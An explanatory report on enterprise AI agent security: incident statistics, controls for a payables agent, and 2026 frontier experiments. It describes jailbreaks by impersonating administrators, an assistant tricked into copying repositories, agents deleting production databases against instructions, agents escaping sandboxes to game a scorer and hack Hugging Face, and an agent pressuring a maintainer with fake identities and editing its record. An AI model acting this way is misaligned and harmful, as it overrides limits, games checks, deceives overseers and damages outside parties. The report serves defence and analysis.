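A limit that is too low can stop much of an agent's legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues tried a limit of five consecutive tool steps on 60 honest jobs that needed eight to 12 steps, and it interrupted all of them. In a different test, agents completed 13 of 24 jobs with a fixed cap of 10 cents, and 22 with a cap that rose to as much as 16 cents when ordinary software confirmed progress.

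The second result would be stronger evidence for linking the budget to progress if Zhang and colleagues had also tested a fixed cap of 16 cents. As it is, some of the improvement may have come simply from allowing more money, although average costs rose only from 9.9 to 11.3 cents. Checking progress still helps during a loop, because an agent that achieves nothing never receives the extra budget. For the payables agent, the software could release more money once it had found a matching order in the database, but not because the agent claimed to be nearly finished.

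Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. If the payables agent reaches its cap just after emailing a supplier a question, a new run may send the question again. The software should therefore record completed actions and pass the unfinished invoice to the clerk.

The clerk's time is also a sensible starting point for setting the cap. The agent saves about two minutes per invoice, worth $1, so a run that costs more than $1 costs more than it saves. A cap on the whole day's work needs more margin, because if it stopped all 100 invoices by mistake, the clerk would need more than three extra hours to process them, at a cost of about $100.

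## How common are these failures in companies, and how costly?

To decide how much protection is worth paying for, the wholesaler would need to know how often agents fail and what a typical failure costs. The available evidence consists of collections of public reports, professional security tests, surveys and expert rankings, much of it from companies that sell protection.

### Cyera's collection of public reports

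Halamish and Tokarev (2026), two researchers at the security company Cyera, looked for cases of AI systems causing damage by themselves. Their paper, *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, draws on 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from incident databases, the security press and practitioners' posts. They judged 344 relevant to enterprises. In 188 of those, an AI system harmed a company's production systems with no attacker involved.

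These 188 cases can't show how common prompt injection or compromised tools are, because Halamish and Tokarev left out every case involving an attacker. They describe few of the other 156 cases. The "financial harm" category includes runaway bills, but it also includes trading agents that lost their owners' capital. The category's size is also uncertain, because the article's text and chart give different figures.

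| Type of damage | Cases in the text | Cases in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 | 69 |
| Disrupted service | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden corruption of data | 23 | 29 |
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 |
| Sum | 137 | 138 |

Halamish and Tokarev give the total as 137 in both places. They also list 59 cases of poor access control and 22 of data exposure, so the overall total should be 218 instead of 188. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev don't mention any overlap. Deletion makes up about half of the damage on either count, so that finding is fairly reliable. The count of financial harm, which matters most for overspending, could be off by almost half.

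The article's reports were sorted with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, and the results were then reviewed by hand. Some cases fit the article's subject only loosely, such as the robotaxis that froze and stranded passengers, which are included among the disrupted services. The article also blames AI for exposing 3.7 million customer records at Sears, although it describes the cause as a publicly accessible database or API, which is an ordinary software setup mistake.

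Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that public reports favour dramatic cases and that failures which leave no trace are almost certainly undercounted. News outlets report a deleted database, but probably not a payables agent that occasionally misreads a quantity.

The paper reports 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which it attributes to companies letting coding agents work unattended. That is plausible, but the number of agents was also growing. For example, if the number of agents quadrupled while reports tripled, each agent would be less likely to cause a reported incident.

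### PocketOS and accidental deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, took seconds to delete the company's production database and then its backups. The agent was doing a routine engineering task, and nobody had attacked it. The case falls outside prompt injection, compromised tools and overspending, but it belongs to the largest category of damage in Cyera's collection.

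Halamish and Tokarev describe two similar cases. In one, an internal agent troubleshooting a fault at Amazon's cloud business deleted and recreated part of a production system, causing an outage of about 13 hours. In the other, a user reported that an agent had deleted much of a Windows system drive after running unattended for about 40 minutes.

They argue that the most expensive incidents came from software "doing exactly what it was told". PocketOS is a poor example, because by their own account the agent overrode explicit safety instructions. A better explanation is that the agent's access was too broad. The wholesaler's payables agent could also ignore its instructions, but it couldn't delete a purchase order because its lookup tool was read-only.

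In almost all the deletion cases, a coding agent could run commands or change a code repository, and nobody had to confirm destructive commands. A software company should take these cases seriously, but they are much less relevant to an agent that sorts tickets with a few narrow tools.

### What incident databases count

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, also runs a monitor of AI incidents, which was one of Cyera's sources. The OECD has no security product to sell, but its monitor relies on news articles, some of which are about surveys. The OECD's *Heightened Security Risks in AI Agent Adoption* (2025) labels coverage of one such survey an "AI incident", while noting that the article doesn't describe a specific event that caused direct harm. The OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026) classes a similar story as a hazard, meaning that harm is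 plausible but not reported.

One survey can become a news story and then an entry in an incident database. Cyera's review cut 7,246 reports to 344, presumably removing many such entries, so the larger number is not a count of AI failures in companies.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for programmers, compiles round-ups of generative AI exploits. Its *GenAI Exploit Round-up Report Q1 2026* (OWASP, 2026) covers January 1 to April 11, 2026, and isn't meant to be exhaustive. One of its main cases is a breach of Mexican government agencies that exposed roughly 150 gigabytes of data, according to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*. The attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to find weaknesses and develop ways to exploit them. The case concerns criminals' use of AI, not the failure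 of an agent that the agencies had deployed.

OWASP (2025) explains that a round-up from the previous year combined documented attacks with research that had only uncovered weaknesses. The round-up drew on online sources and reports that people sent in. Such collections help readers learn how attacks work, but the number of entries depends on what people submit and what the editors choose.

### What professional testers find

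Professional testers can find weaknesses that nobody has reported. Mandiant concluded from its work in 2025 that the most pressing problems were often a lack of basic controls and rarely new attacks specific to AI. For example, companies lacked a record of which AI systems they had, what software those systems contained and who could reach the data.

Mandiant describes a client whose leaders worried that someone would steal their AI model or poison its training data, and told the security team to prevent both. But the application used an outside company's model, so the client had no model to steal or training data to poison. Mandiant contrasts this with an ordinary design flaw in which developers stored a chatbot's conversations in the browser's history, where an attacker with access to the user's device could steal or alter them.

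Several of its successful attacks also began with old flaws:

- In multiple cases, a chatbot that looked up order numbers was open to SQL injection, which let the testers retrieve records from the order system.
- In another test, they changed a user ID to plant a lasting instruction in someone else's profile. The agent then emailed private data to the testers whenever that person logged in.
- One chatbot handled a hostile message safely in conversation but not when asked to summarize the application's log. The software loaded the raw message from the log in a browser, which gave the testers access to other cloud systems.

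The second attack combined prompt injection with an old flaw, a faulty permission check. A company that counted the attack only as prompt injection might buy a text filter and leave the permission check unfixed.

Mandiant doesn't report how many systems it tested or how many had each flaw, so its claim about what is common rests on its consultants' judgement. Its clients chose to pay for security work, so they may be more careful than other companies or more worried about a particular system. The tests show what a skilled attacker could do, but they don't measure how often criminals do it. Mandiant also sells these tests and recommends them in the report, although a firm seeking business might stress exotic threats more than missing inventories.

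### The claim that 65% of companies had an incident

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. It reported that 65% of organizations had had at least one incident related to AI agents in the past year. Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, while the alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

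The figure depends on what respondents counted as an incident. Neither the press release nor the public summary of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) defines the term. Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) refers to a security incident "involving an AI agent or autonomous workflow", which could include older kinds of automation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* describes incidents caused by the use of agents, which is a narrower claim. If a thief copied the payables agent's database key from a laptop and used it to read orders, the incident would involve the agent even though the agent hadn't caused it.

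The most common consequence reported in the survey was data exposure, at 61%, followed by operational disruption at 43%, unintended actions in business processes at 41%, financial losses at 35% and service delays at 31%. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* gives these as shares of the organizations that had incidents. If so, about 40% of all respondents' organizations had data exposed and about 23% lost money. But Token Security's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) describes the 61% as a share of incidents rather than of organizations. None of these accounts gives the losses in dollars.

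All of the roughly 272 respondents who reported incidents also reported a material impact, which is suspicious. If 2% of such organizations had seen only harmless incidents, a random sample of 272 would have about a 0.4% chance of including none of them. Respondents may have counted an event as an incident only if it caused harm, or the questionnaire may have led them to name a consequence.

The Cloud Security Alliance's other recent survey, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), reports a much lower figure. It found that 47% of 445 respondents had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. The alliance ran the survey in September and November 2025, and a different security vendor, Zenity, paid for it and helped write the questions.

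Random samples of this size would each have a margin of error of about five percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain an 18-point gap. Agent use may have grown between the surveys, but differences in wording and respondents probably contributed too. Neither press release explains how the alliance recruited respondents, and people who have had an incident may be more willing to answer.

Vendors can also make a result sound stronger than it is. In the Zenity survey, 53% said agents exceeded their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes", and 8% said they never did. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, described such violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". His figure seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never", even people who had rarely seen it happen.

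The surveys could also miss incidents. In the Token Security survey, 82% of respondents had discovered agents they didn't know about, and they couldn't have reported incidents involving agents they still hadn't discovered. Respondents' confidence in their security is a poor guide to whether they have had incidents. In another industry survey, covered by SecurityBrief Asia, 72% of those who felt "very confident" about preventing unauthorized AI access to data had had an unauthorized access incident in the past year.

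These surveys are decent evidence that many security staff believe their agents have caused or contributed to problems. They don't show that two thirds of companies have suffered any of the three failures, because the published results don't separate prompt injection, compromised tools and overspending.

### Why a high ranking doesn't mean a frequent failure

OWASP publishes a list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. It based earlier editions on practitioners' judgement alone, but also used incident data for the August 2026 edition. According to the security company ReversingLabs, OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the data for one quarter.

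| Risk on OWASP's list | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Related failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Hostile text redirects an agent |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | An agent deletes a database it had no need to change |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | An attacker adds hostile code to a package |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | An agent runs up a large bill |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | An agent reports a false match and someone acts on it |

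Prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten LLM risks on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be true, but the count would also be low if few criminals had tried, if victims hadn't noticed or if stolen passwords offered an easier way in. Adaptive attackers have beaten most of the published defences that researchers tested, so good defences are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

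Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or freedom than it needs. Michael Bargury of Zenity, quoted by OWASP (2026), says the experts and the incident data agree most clearly on this risk. That agreement makes its rise from sixth to third in the ranking more credible than if only opinion had changed. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to the high ranking because he thinks agents need more freedom to find and repair their own faults. He is objecting to the remedy and doesn't dispute that agents with too much access cause damage.

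A risk can also change rank because OWASP redefines it. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) attributes the rise of unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth to a change of emphasis, from attacks that make a service unavailable to attacks that cost the victim far more than the attacker. The rise therefore isn't evidence that runaway bills became more common. Supply-chain risks fell a place in the year of the LiteLLM compromises, so a fall isn't evidence that a risk became less common either. The list ranks risks against one another, so the order could stay the same even if every failure became twice as frequent and twice as serious.

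Another weakness of the incident data is that vulnerability databases record flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak is listed in one, although Microsoft knew of no victims. A count that includes such entries partly measures how hard researchers look for flaws.

The gap between opinion and data was widest for misinformation, which practitioners ranked near the bottom even though it was near the top in the incident records. At the wholesaler, an example would be the payables agent confidently reporting that an invoice matches an order when it doesn't. This can happen without an attacker, even when the agent has exactly the access it should. Ordinary wrong answers may therefore cause more trouble than the three failures that get most of the attention.

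### Failure rates and average losses

None of these sources can be used to calculate a failure rate per agent. Cyera and OWASP counted reports without knowing how many agents were running, and the surveys counted organizations, which may have one agent or hundreds.

The risk per agent implied by the survey depends heavily on how many agents each company runs. Suppose 65% of companies had at least one incident in a year, and each agent had the same independent chance of having one. That chance would be about 19% if every company ran five agents, roughly nine times the 2% chance if every company ran 50.

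An average loss can't be calculated either. For runaway spending, the largest loss in Khan's catalogue was about $2,150, compared with about $50,000 in Mandiant's case. Halamish and Tokarev mention a $47,000 incident and claim that spending limits would have reduced it to $200, but don't explain how they got that figure. IDC's budget survey doesn't separate waste from useful work. For stolen data, public records mostly give the number of organizations affected, without dollar losses.

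Even a complete list of losses might produce a misleading average. If 99 runaway loops cost $200 each and one cost $50,000, the average would be $698, more than three times what almost every victim paid. A company that budgeted for the average would set aside too much in most years and far too little in the worst one.

The wholesaler can get a better estimate of how often its own agent makes ordinary mistakes. If the clerk carefully checked all 2,200 invoices from one month against the original documents and found no errors by the agent, the wholesaler could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 0.14%, or roughly three invoices a month. This assumes that errors are independent and the work doesn't change. The check would provide almost no evidence about prompt injection unless some of the invoices contained hostile text.

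## Which controls limit all three kinds of loss?

The wholesaler can measure its agent's ordinary mistakes, but it can't predict which supplier will hide text in an invoice, which software firm will be hacked or which server will fail. It therefore needs controls that limit the damage whatever the cause. Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce these controls, because written instructions to the model are least reliable when something has already misled it.

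### Four weaknesses NVIDIA kept finding

NVIDIA has a team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The company's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* covers six months of the team's tests on agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. The agents the team exploited usually had the same four weaknesses.

The most common weakness was that agents did not restrict who could use them. Several agents held individual employees' credentials but responded to anyone on the internal network, so a tester could use a colleague's access through the agent. Testers could often also extract the credentials and use them elsewhere. Agents that ignored unauthorized users were much harder to attack.

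The second weakness was a tool that could run any code. A list of approved commands gives limited protection because coding agents need commands that install packages and run tests, and these commands run whatever code the package or test contains. An agent that can only write files may still be vulnerable to this attack if it can change a file that another program later runs.

The other two weaknesses were unrestricted outbound traffic and exposed secrets. If an agent's computer can connect to any address, an attacker can copy data out or take direct control of the machine. Where network limits prevented this, the testers had to work through the agent itself, which was slower and less reliable. They still got some passwords and keys through a series of small requests that led the agent to display them in the chat.

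Companies most often tried to prevent such attacks with a prompt telling the model to avoid dangerous actions, sometimes adding a second model as a judge. The testers got past these defenses by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system. One agent then wrote and ran a program that gave them remote control of its computer. NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it tested or how many it broke, so its findings are useful as a checklist but don't measure how common each weakness is.

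Some automated reviewers do better than that. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode in Claude Code on 72 injection scenarios, ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three models tested. But the attacks were fixed and had been developed against an older model. In a separate pilot with Apollo Research, the reviewer still missed 7% of synthetic attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it. A reviewer like this is a useful extra layer, but withholding permission for an action blocks it every time.

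### A separate identity and narrow access

An agent with its own identity, like Microsoft's payables agent, logs in with its own keys, so the company can cut off its access without locking out an employee. In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend giving agents their own identities, keeping a register of approved agents, and refusing access to any agent that isn't on it.

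Verifying an agent's identity isn't enough to stop a bad action. The agencies describe an imaginary procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they record every action under the trusted agent's name.

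NVIDIA recommends giving an agent the same permissions as the person using it. That would have stopped the testers who borrowed colleagues' access, but it doesn't solve prompt injection, because the hostile ServiceNow ticket described earlier used an administrator's own permissions. A safer rule is to allow the agent only actions that the user is permitted to take and that the current task requires.

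The wholesaler could apply this rule to each invoice. Before the agent starts, ordinary software could identify the supplier from the sender's verified email address, then let the agent open only that message and that supplier's orders. Hidden text might still fool the model, but the agent couldn't reach rival suppliers' prices.

The software should check permissions at every call. In another of the agencies' scenarios, the software checks a support-ticket agent's permissions only at startup. An attacker who later compromises the agent's scheduling tool can keep using the old approvals and eventually reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

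NVIDIA also recommends keeping passwords and keys in a secrets manager, outside the agent's context window and the environment where its code runs. When a task needs a credential, the agent's software should get a short-lived token limited to that task and cancel it afterwards. An attacker could still use hidden text to misuse the agent's access while the token is valid.

### Mandiant's code-copying test

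NVIDIA advises blocking all network destinations by default and allowing only the few that the agent needs. A Mandiant test described by Help Net Security shows how a list of allowed destinations can be too broad. The test targeted an internal assistant that managed a company's code repositories and the system that tests and releases its software.

Mandiant's testers convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorized security test. They then gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. The company had approved GitHub's domain because the assistant needed it for normal work. The assistant copied sensitive internal repositories to the testers' account.

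Approving the domain approved every account on GitHub, including the attackers'. A better rule would name the repositories that may receive the company's code. The company could enforce it with a tool that holds the company's own GitHub credential, accepts only those repositories and ignores any token supplied in conversation. Many file-sharing and email services need the same controls, because customers and thieves can have accounts on the same site.

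Limits on where an agent can send data also help when nobody is attacking. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

The payables agent's reply tool could be limited to sending messages to the address in the supplier's record. This would prevent hidden text from making the agent send data to a stranger, but a hostile supplier would still receive anything the agent sent to its address.

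### Isolated execution

A sandbox is a restricted environment that keeps an agent's code away from the rest of the computer and network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but hard to maintain, because each new capability needs its own configuration. People are tempted to turn the restrictions off to avoid that work.

A sandbox can also fail when software outside it trusts what the agent produces. Ziv Karliner, chief executive of the security company Pillar Security, writes in SC Media that his researchers presented seven case studies of sandbox escapes involving popular coding tools. The restricted agents escaped by interacting with trusted software outside the sandbox.

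The payables agent doesn't need to run commands, so the wholesaler can leave out the tool for running them. The wholesaler should still isolate the program that opens PDF attachments and any part of the purchase-order server that runs on the wholesaler's own computers. If either contained hostile code, isolation could keep that code away from the payroll system.

### How carefully people approve

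An approval step depends on someone reading the request. Claude Code's high approval rate, described earlier, doesn't show how many requests users read. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the survey respondents, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default.

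A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people may not notice or admit it. Three quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain more privileges more closely.

Approval prompts can also be too vague to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but the script could contain any command.

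Tests of whether people catch bad requests give very different results. Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

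People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. They did better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because the prompts were in plain language and the session was short. They may also have approved some extras deliberately, since a $12 insurance policy could be a good idea. Neither study tested a clerk with a doctored invoice, so the chance that the wholesaler's clerk would catch one is unknown.

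The wholesaler could measure this itself by adding a few fake bad payments to the queue each month and counting how many the clerk rejects. The payment software would have to stop the fake payments from reaching the bank.

### Approving everything or only what matters

Yan compared three ways of asking for approval.

| Method | Prompts per person | Time spent | Extra actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
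| Person approves every action | 18 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| Model approves some actions and sends the rest to the person | 10 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

The second method resembles asking only about important actions, because the model sent all seven extra actions to the person. The number of prompts fell by 44%, but time fell by only 16% because people spent longer on each prompt. The extra time didn't make them noticeably better at blocking. The difference between 59.6% and 53.9% could easily be chance in a study this small.

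Rules set in advance did worst, mostly because people avoided making firm ones. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. Yan completed this group with later recruits who were not randomly assigned, which makes the comparison less certain.

Developers often set rules that are too permissive. In June 2026, about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a standing rule that let the agent run practically any code without asking, according to Anthropic.

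Yan's results don't show that fewer prompts make people more alert, but a session of 18 actions is too short to test the decline that Anthropic measured in longer sessions. The kind of request may matter as well as the number. Claude Code users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were surely about the quality of the plans, but people seem to engage more with a decision they can understand as a whole.

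The payables agent makes about 600 tool calls a day. At Yan's rate of about eight seconds per approval, a clerk would need 80 minutes to check them all, and most would be harmless lookups. If the clerk spent those 80 minutes on the 100 payments instead, each would get 48 seconds, enough to compare the amount with the invoice and the order. Having the clerk review only payments and outgoing replies is a better use of the time, provided that software already restricts the lookups.

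The approval screen should show the original invoice beside the supplier's name and account from the company's records, because hidden text may have influenced the agent's summary.

The joint guidance recommends approval by several agents for moderately risky actions, and also by a human for high-stakes ones. The extra agents may add little protection if they use the same model and read the same invoice, because the same text could fool all of them.

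Refusing a request may not prevent the action either. One of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on. He couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. Software should block the forbidden result, such as a payment to a new account, whichever route the agent takes.

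### Records, stopping and undoing

Activity records should include each tool call, the values in it, the text before it and whether the software allowed it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted a lasting record of this kind. The joint guidance also advises against letting agents write to their own logs. In one of its scenarios, someone asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the evidence because its permissions allow it.

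Records can also trigger alerts. A Google Cloud summary of Mandiant's advice suggests watching for illogical sequences, such as an agent that queries a sensitive database and immediately contacts an outside service. The payables agent does almost the same thing whenever it looks up an order and writes to a supplier, so the wholesaler would need a narrower test, such as checking whether a reply contains another supplier's name.

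The UK's NCSC advises organizations to keep an emergency shutdown that can "pull the plug" on an agent, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. Besides closing the agent's program, the shutdown should cancel its credentials and hold any queued payments, because other software could restart the program or a thief could have the agent's key. Karliner recommends testing all of this before giving the agent more autonomy. An earlier NCSC post, which New Business reprints, advises deciding who can stop the agent before connecting it to real data.

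Some actions can't be undone. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and couldn't reverse the change. The wholesaler can't recall an email, but it could hold approved payments until the end of the day to give staff a few hours to cancel one.

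### The controls applied to the payables agent

The table applies these controls to the earlier examples: an invoice with a hidden request for rivals' prices, a purchase-order server that returns false orders to match false invoices, and an agent that keeps repeating a failed lookup.

| Control | Injected email | Compromised connector | Runaway loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Records which agent sent the prices | Records which agent prepared the payments | Records which agent spent the money |
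| Access to one supplier's messages and orders | Prevents the theft if the sender check works | No effect on false orders | No effect |
| Short-lived credentials | No effect | Limits later use of stolen keys | No effect |
| Restricted destinations | Limits replies to addresses on record | Limits data theft by code on the wholesaler's computers | No effect |
| Isolated execution | No effect | Limits the spread to other systems | No effect |
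| Approval of replies and payments | Prevents the theft if the clerk notices the prices | Prevents payment if the clerk checks an independent record | No effect |
| Step limit and spending cap | No effect | No effect | Limits the bill |
| Activity log | Records the email | Records the false results | Records the repeated calls |
| Shutdown and undo | Limits further emails | Limits the loss to payments already sent | Limits further charges |

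The clerk's approval is weakest against the compromised connector. The false invoice and the false order match, so comparing them more carefully doesn't help. The clerk needs a record from another source, such as the warehouse's delivery note.

No control in the table prevents all three kinds of loss. The log and the shutdown help in every case, but the log only records the loss, and the shutdown works only after someone notices it. The wholesaler should first restrict the agent to one supplier's data, require approval for replies, check payments against delivery notes and add a hard spending cap. Together, these changes cover all three failures, and the data restriction and spending cap don't depend on the clerk's attention.

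### What official guidance requires

The agencies' joint guidance, published on May 1, 2026 (CISA, 2026), recommends most of the controls above but doesn't legally require them. It also advises using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The payables agent hardly qualifies, because it reads bank details and prepares payments. Most of the agents in Pan and colleagues' survey retrieve confidential data, so many existing agents hardly qualify either.

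The guidance refers readers to work on zero trust by NIST, the US standards agency. Under zero trust, a system checks each request even if it comes from inside the company's network. Zero trust applies to people and ordinary software as well as agents.

In May, the NCSC advised companies not to deploy an agent whose actions they can't understand, monitor or contain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The advice draws on ETSI EN 304 223, a European technical standard that sets out basic security requirements for AI systems. A second NCSC post, on August 20, recommended sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access. The NCSC plans to replace this interim advice with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

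After a loss, a customer or regulator may ask why a company ignored published guidance, even if it was voluntary. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), tells companies to anticipate stricter compliance expectations and keep records of how they reduced their risks.

### Who pays for the loss

DIGIT reports that the NCSC says a person must be accountable for deploying an agent, for its access and safeguards, and for the consequences. That assigns responsibility within the company, but the agencies' guidance doesn't settle how the company, its software vendor and its insurer should divide a loss.

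Agents can also obscure what led to an action, which makes it hard to decide who is liable, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals. If the purchase-order server returned a false order and the clerk approved the payment, the software firm could blame the clerk and the wholesaler could blame the firm. A log of what the server returned would help the wholesaler's case.

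Before any loss occurs, the wholesaler should make sure its contract with the software firm states who pays if a compromised server leads to a false payment. It should also ask its insurer whether the policy covers a fraudulent payment that an employee approved, or a large bill for model usage that involved no break-in.

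## How do these risks compare with those of frontier agent experiments?

A contract can settle who pays when a company's own agent or software supplier causes a loss, but not when the agent belongs to someone with whom the company has no contract. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each reported that agents in their experiments had acted against outside organizations or people without permission. A frontier agent experiment is a training run or test of a highly capable agent, often with long tasks and some safeguards removed. Most of these agents were trying to finish their assigned tasks, and no outside attacker had hijacked them.

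### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents from OpenAI's internal security tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents ran in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents found flaws in a service that the sandboxes shared, then used it to exchange messages and reach the internet.

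OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, which has the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

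The agents most often joined to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked so they could trick it. Within four hours of the first message, agents had developed a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They then read ExploitGym's published paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the days of hacking didn't improve their scores. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

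The test's difficulty contributed to the attack. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents most involved also used unusually large amounts of reasoning, and some tried increasingly risky methods instead of giving up.

OpenAI had not applied the safeguards that its customers get, and it wasn't running its usual monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI estimates that these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't understand its significance.

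An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. METR took no payment for the investigation, but its agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The claim that better monitoring would have caught the attack therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

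### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500.

The agents had to find a flag hidden on another machine. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. The models had their normal safety training but lacked the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its products. They broke in with basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

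In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In all four, it recognized that the system was real and carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

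An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. That is fair for the early part of each run, because the models had false information about where they were, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after working out where it really was. Anthropic sees hints that newer models behave better, although it acknowledges three isolated incidents can't establish this.

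### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models in late July. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the institute's had permission to use the internet and didn't break out of their sandbox. The institute had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

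Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-task actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These shares are rough even for this test, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert and has found no resulting real-world harm.

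A mistake in some prompts made the agents conclude that the challenge had no permitted solution. But agents also went outside the task in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly. The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

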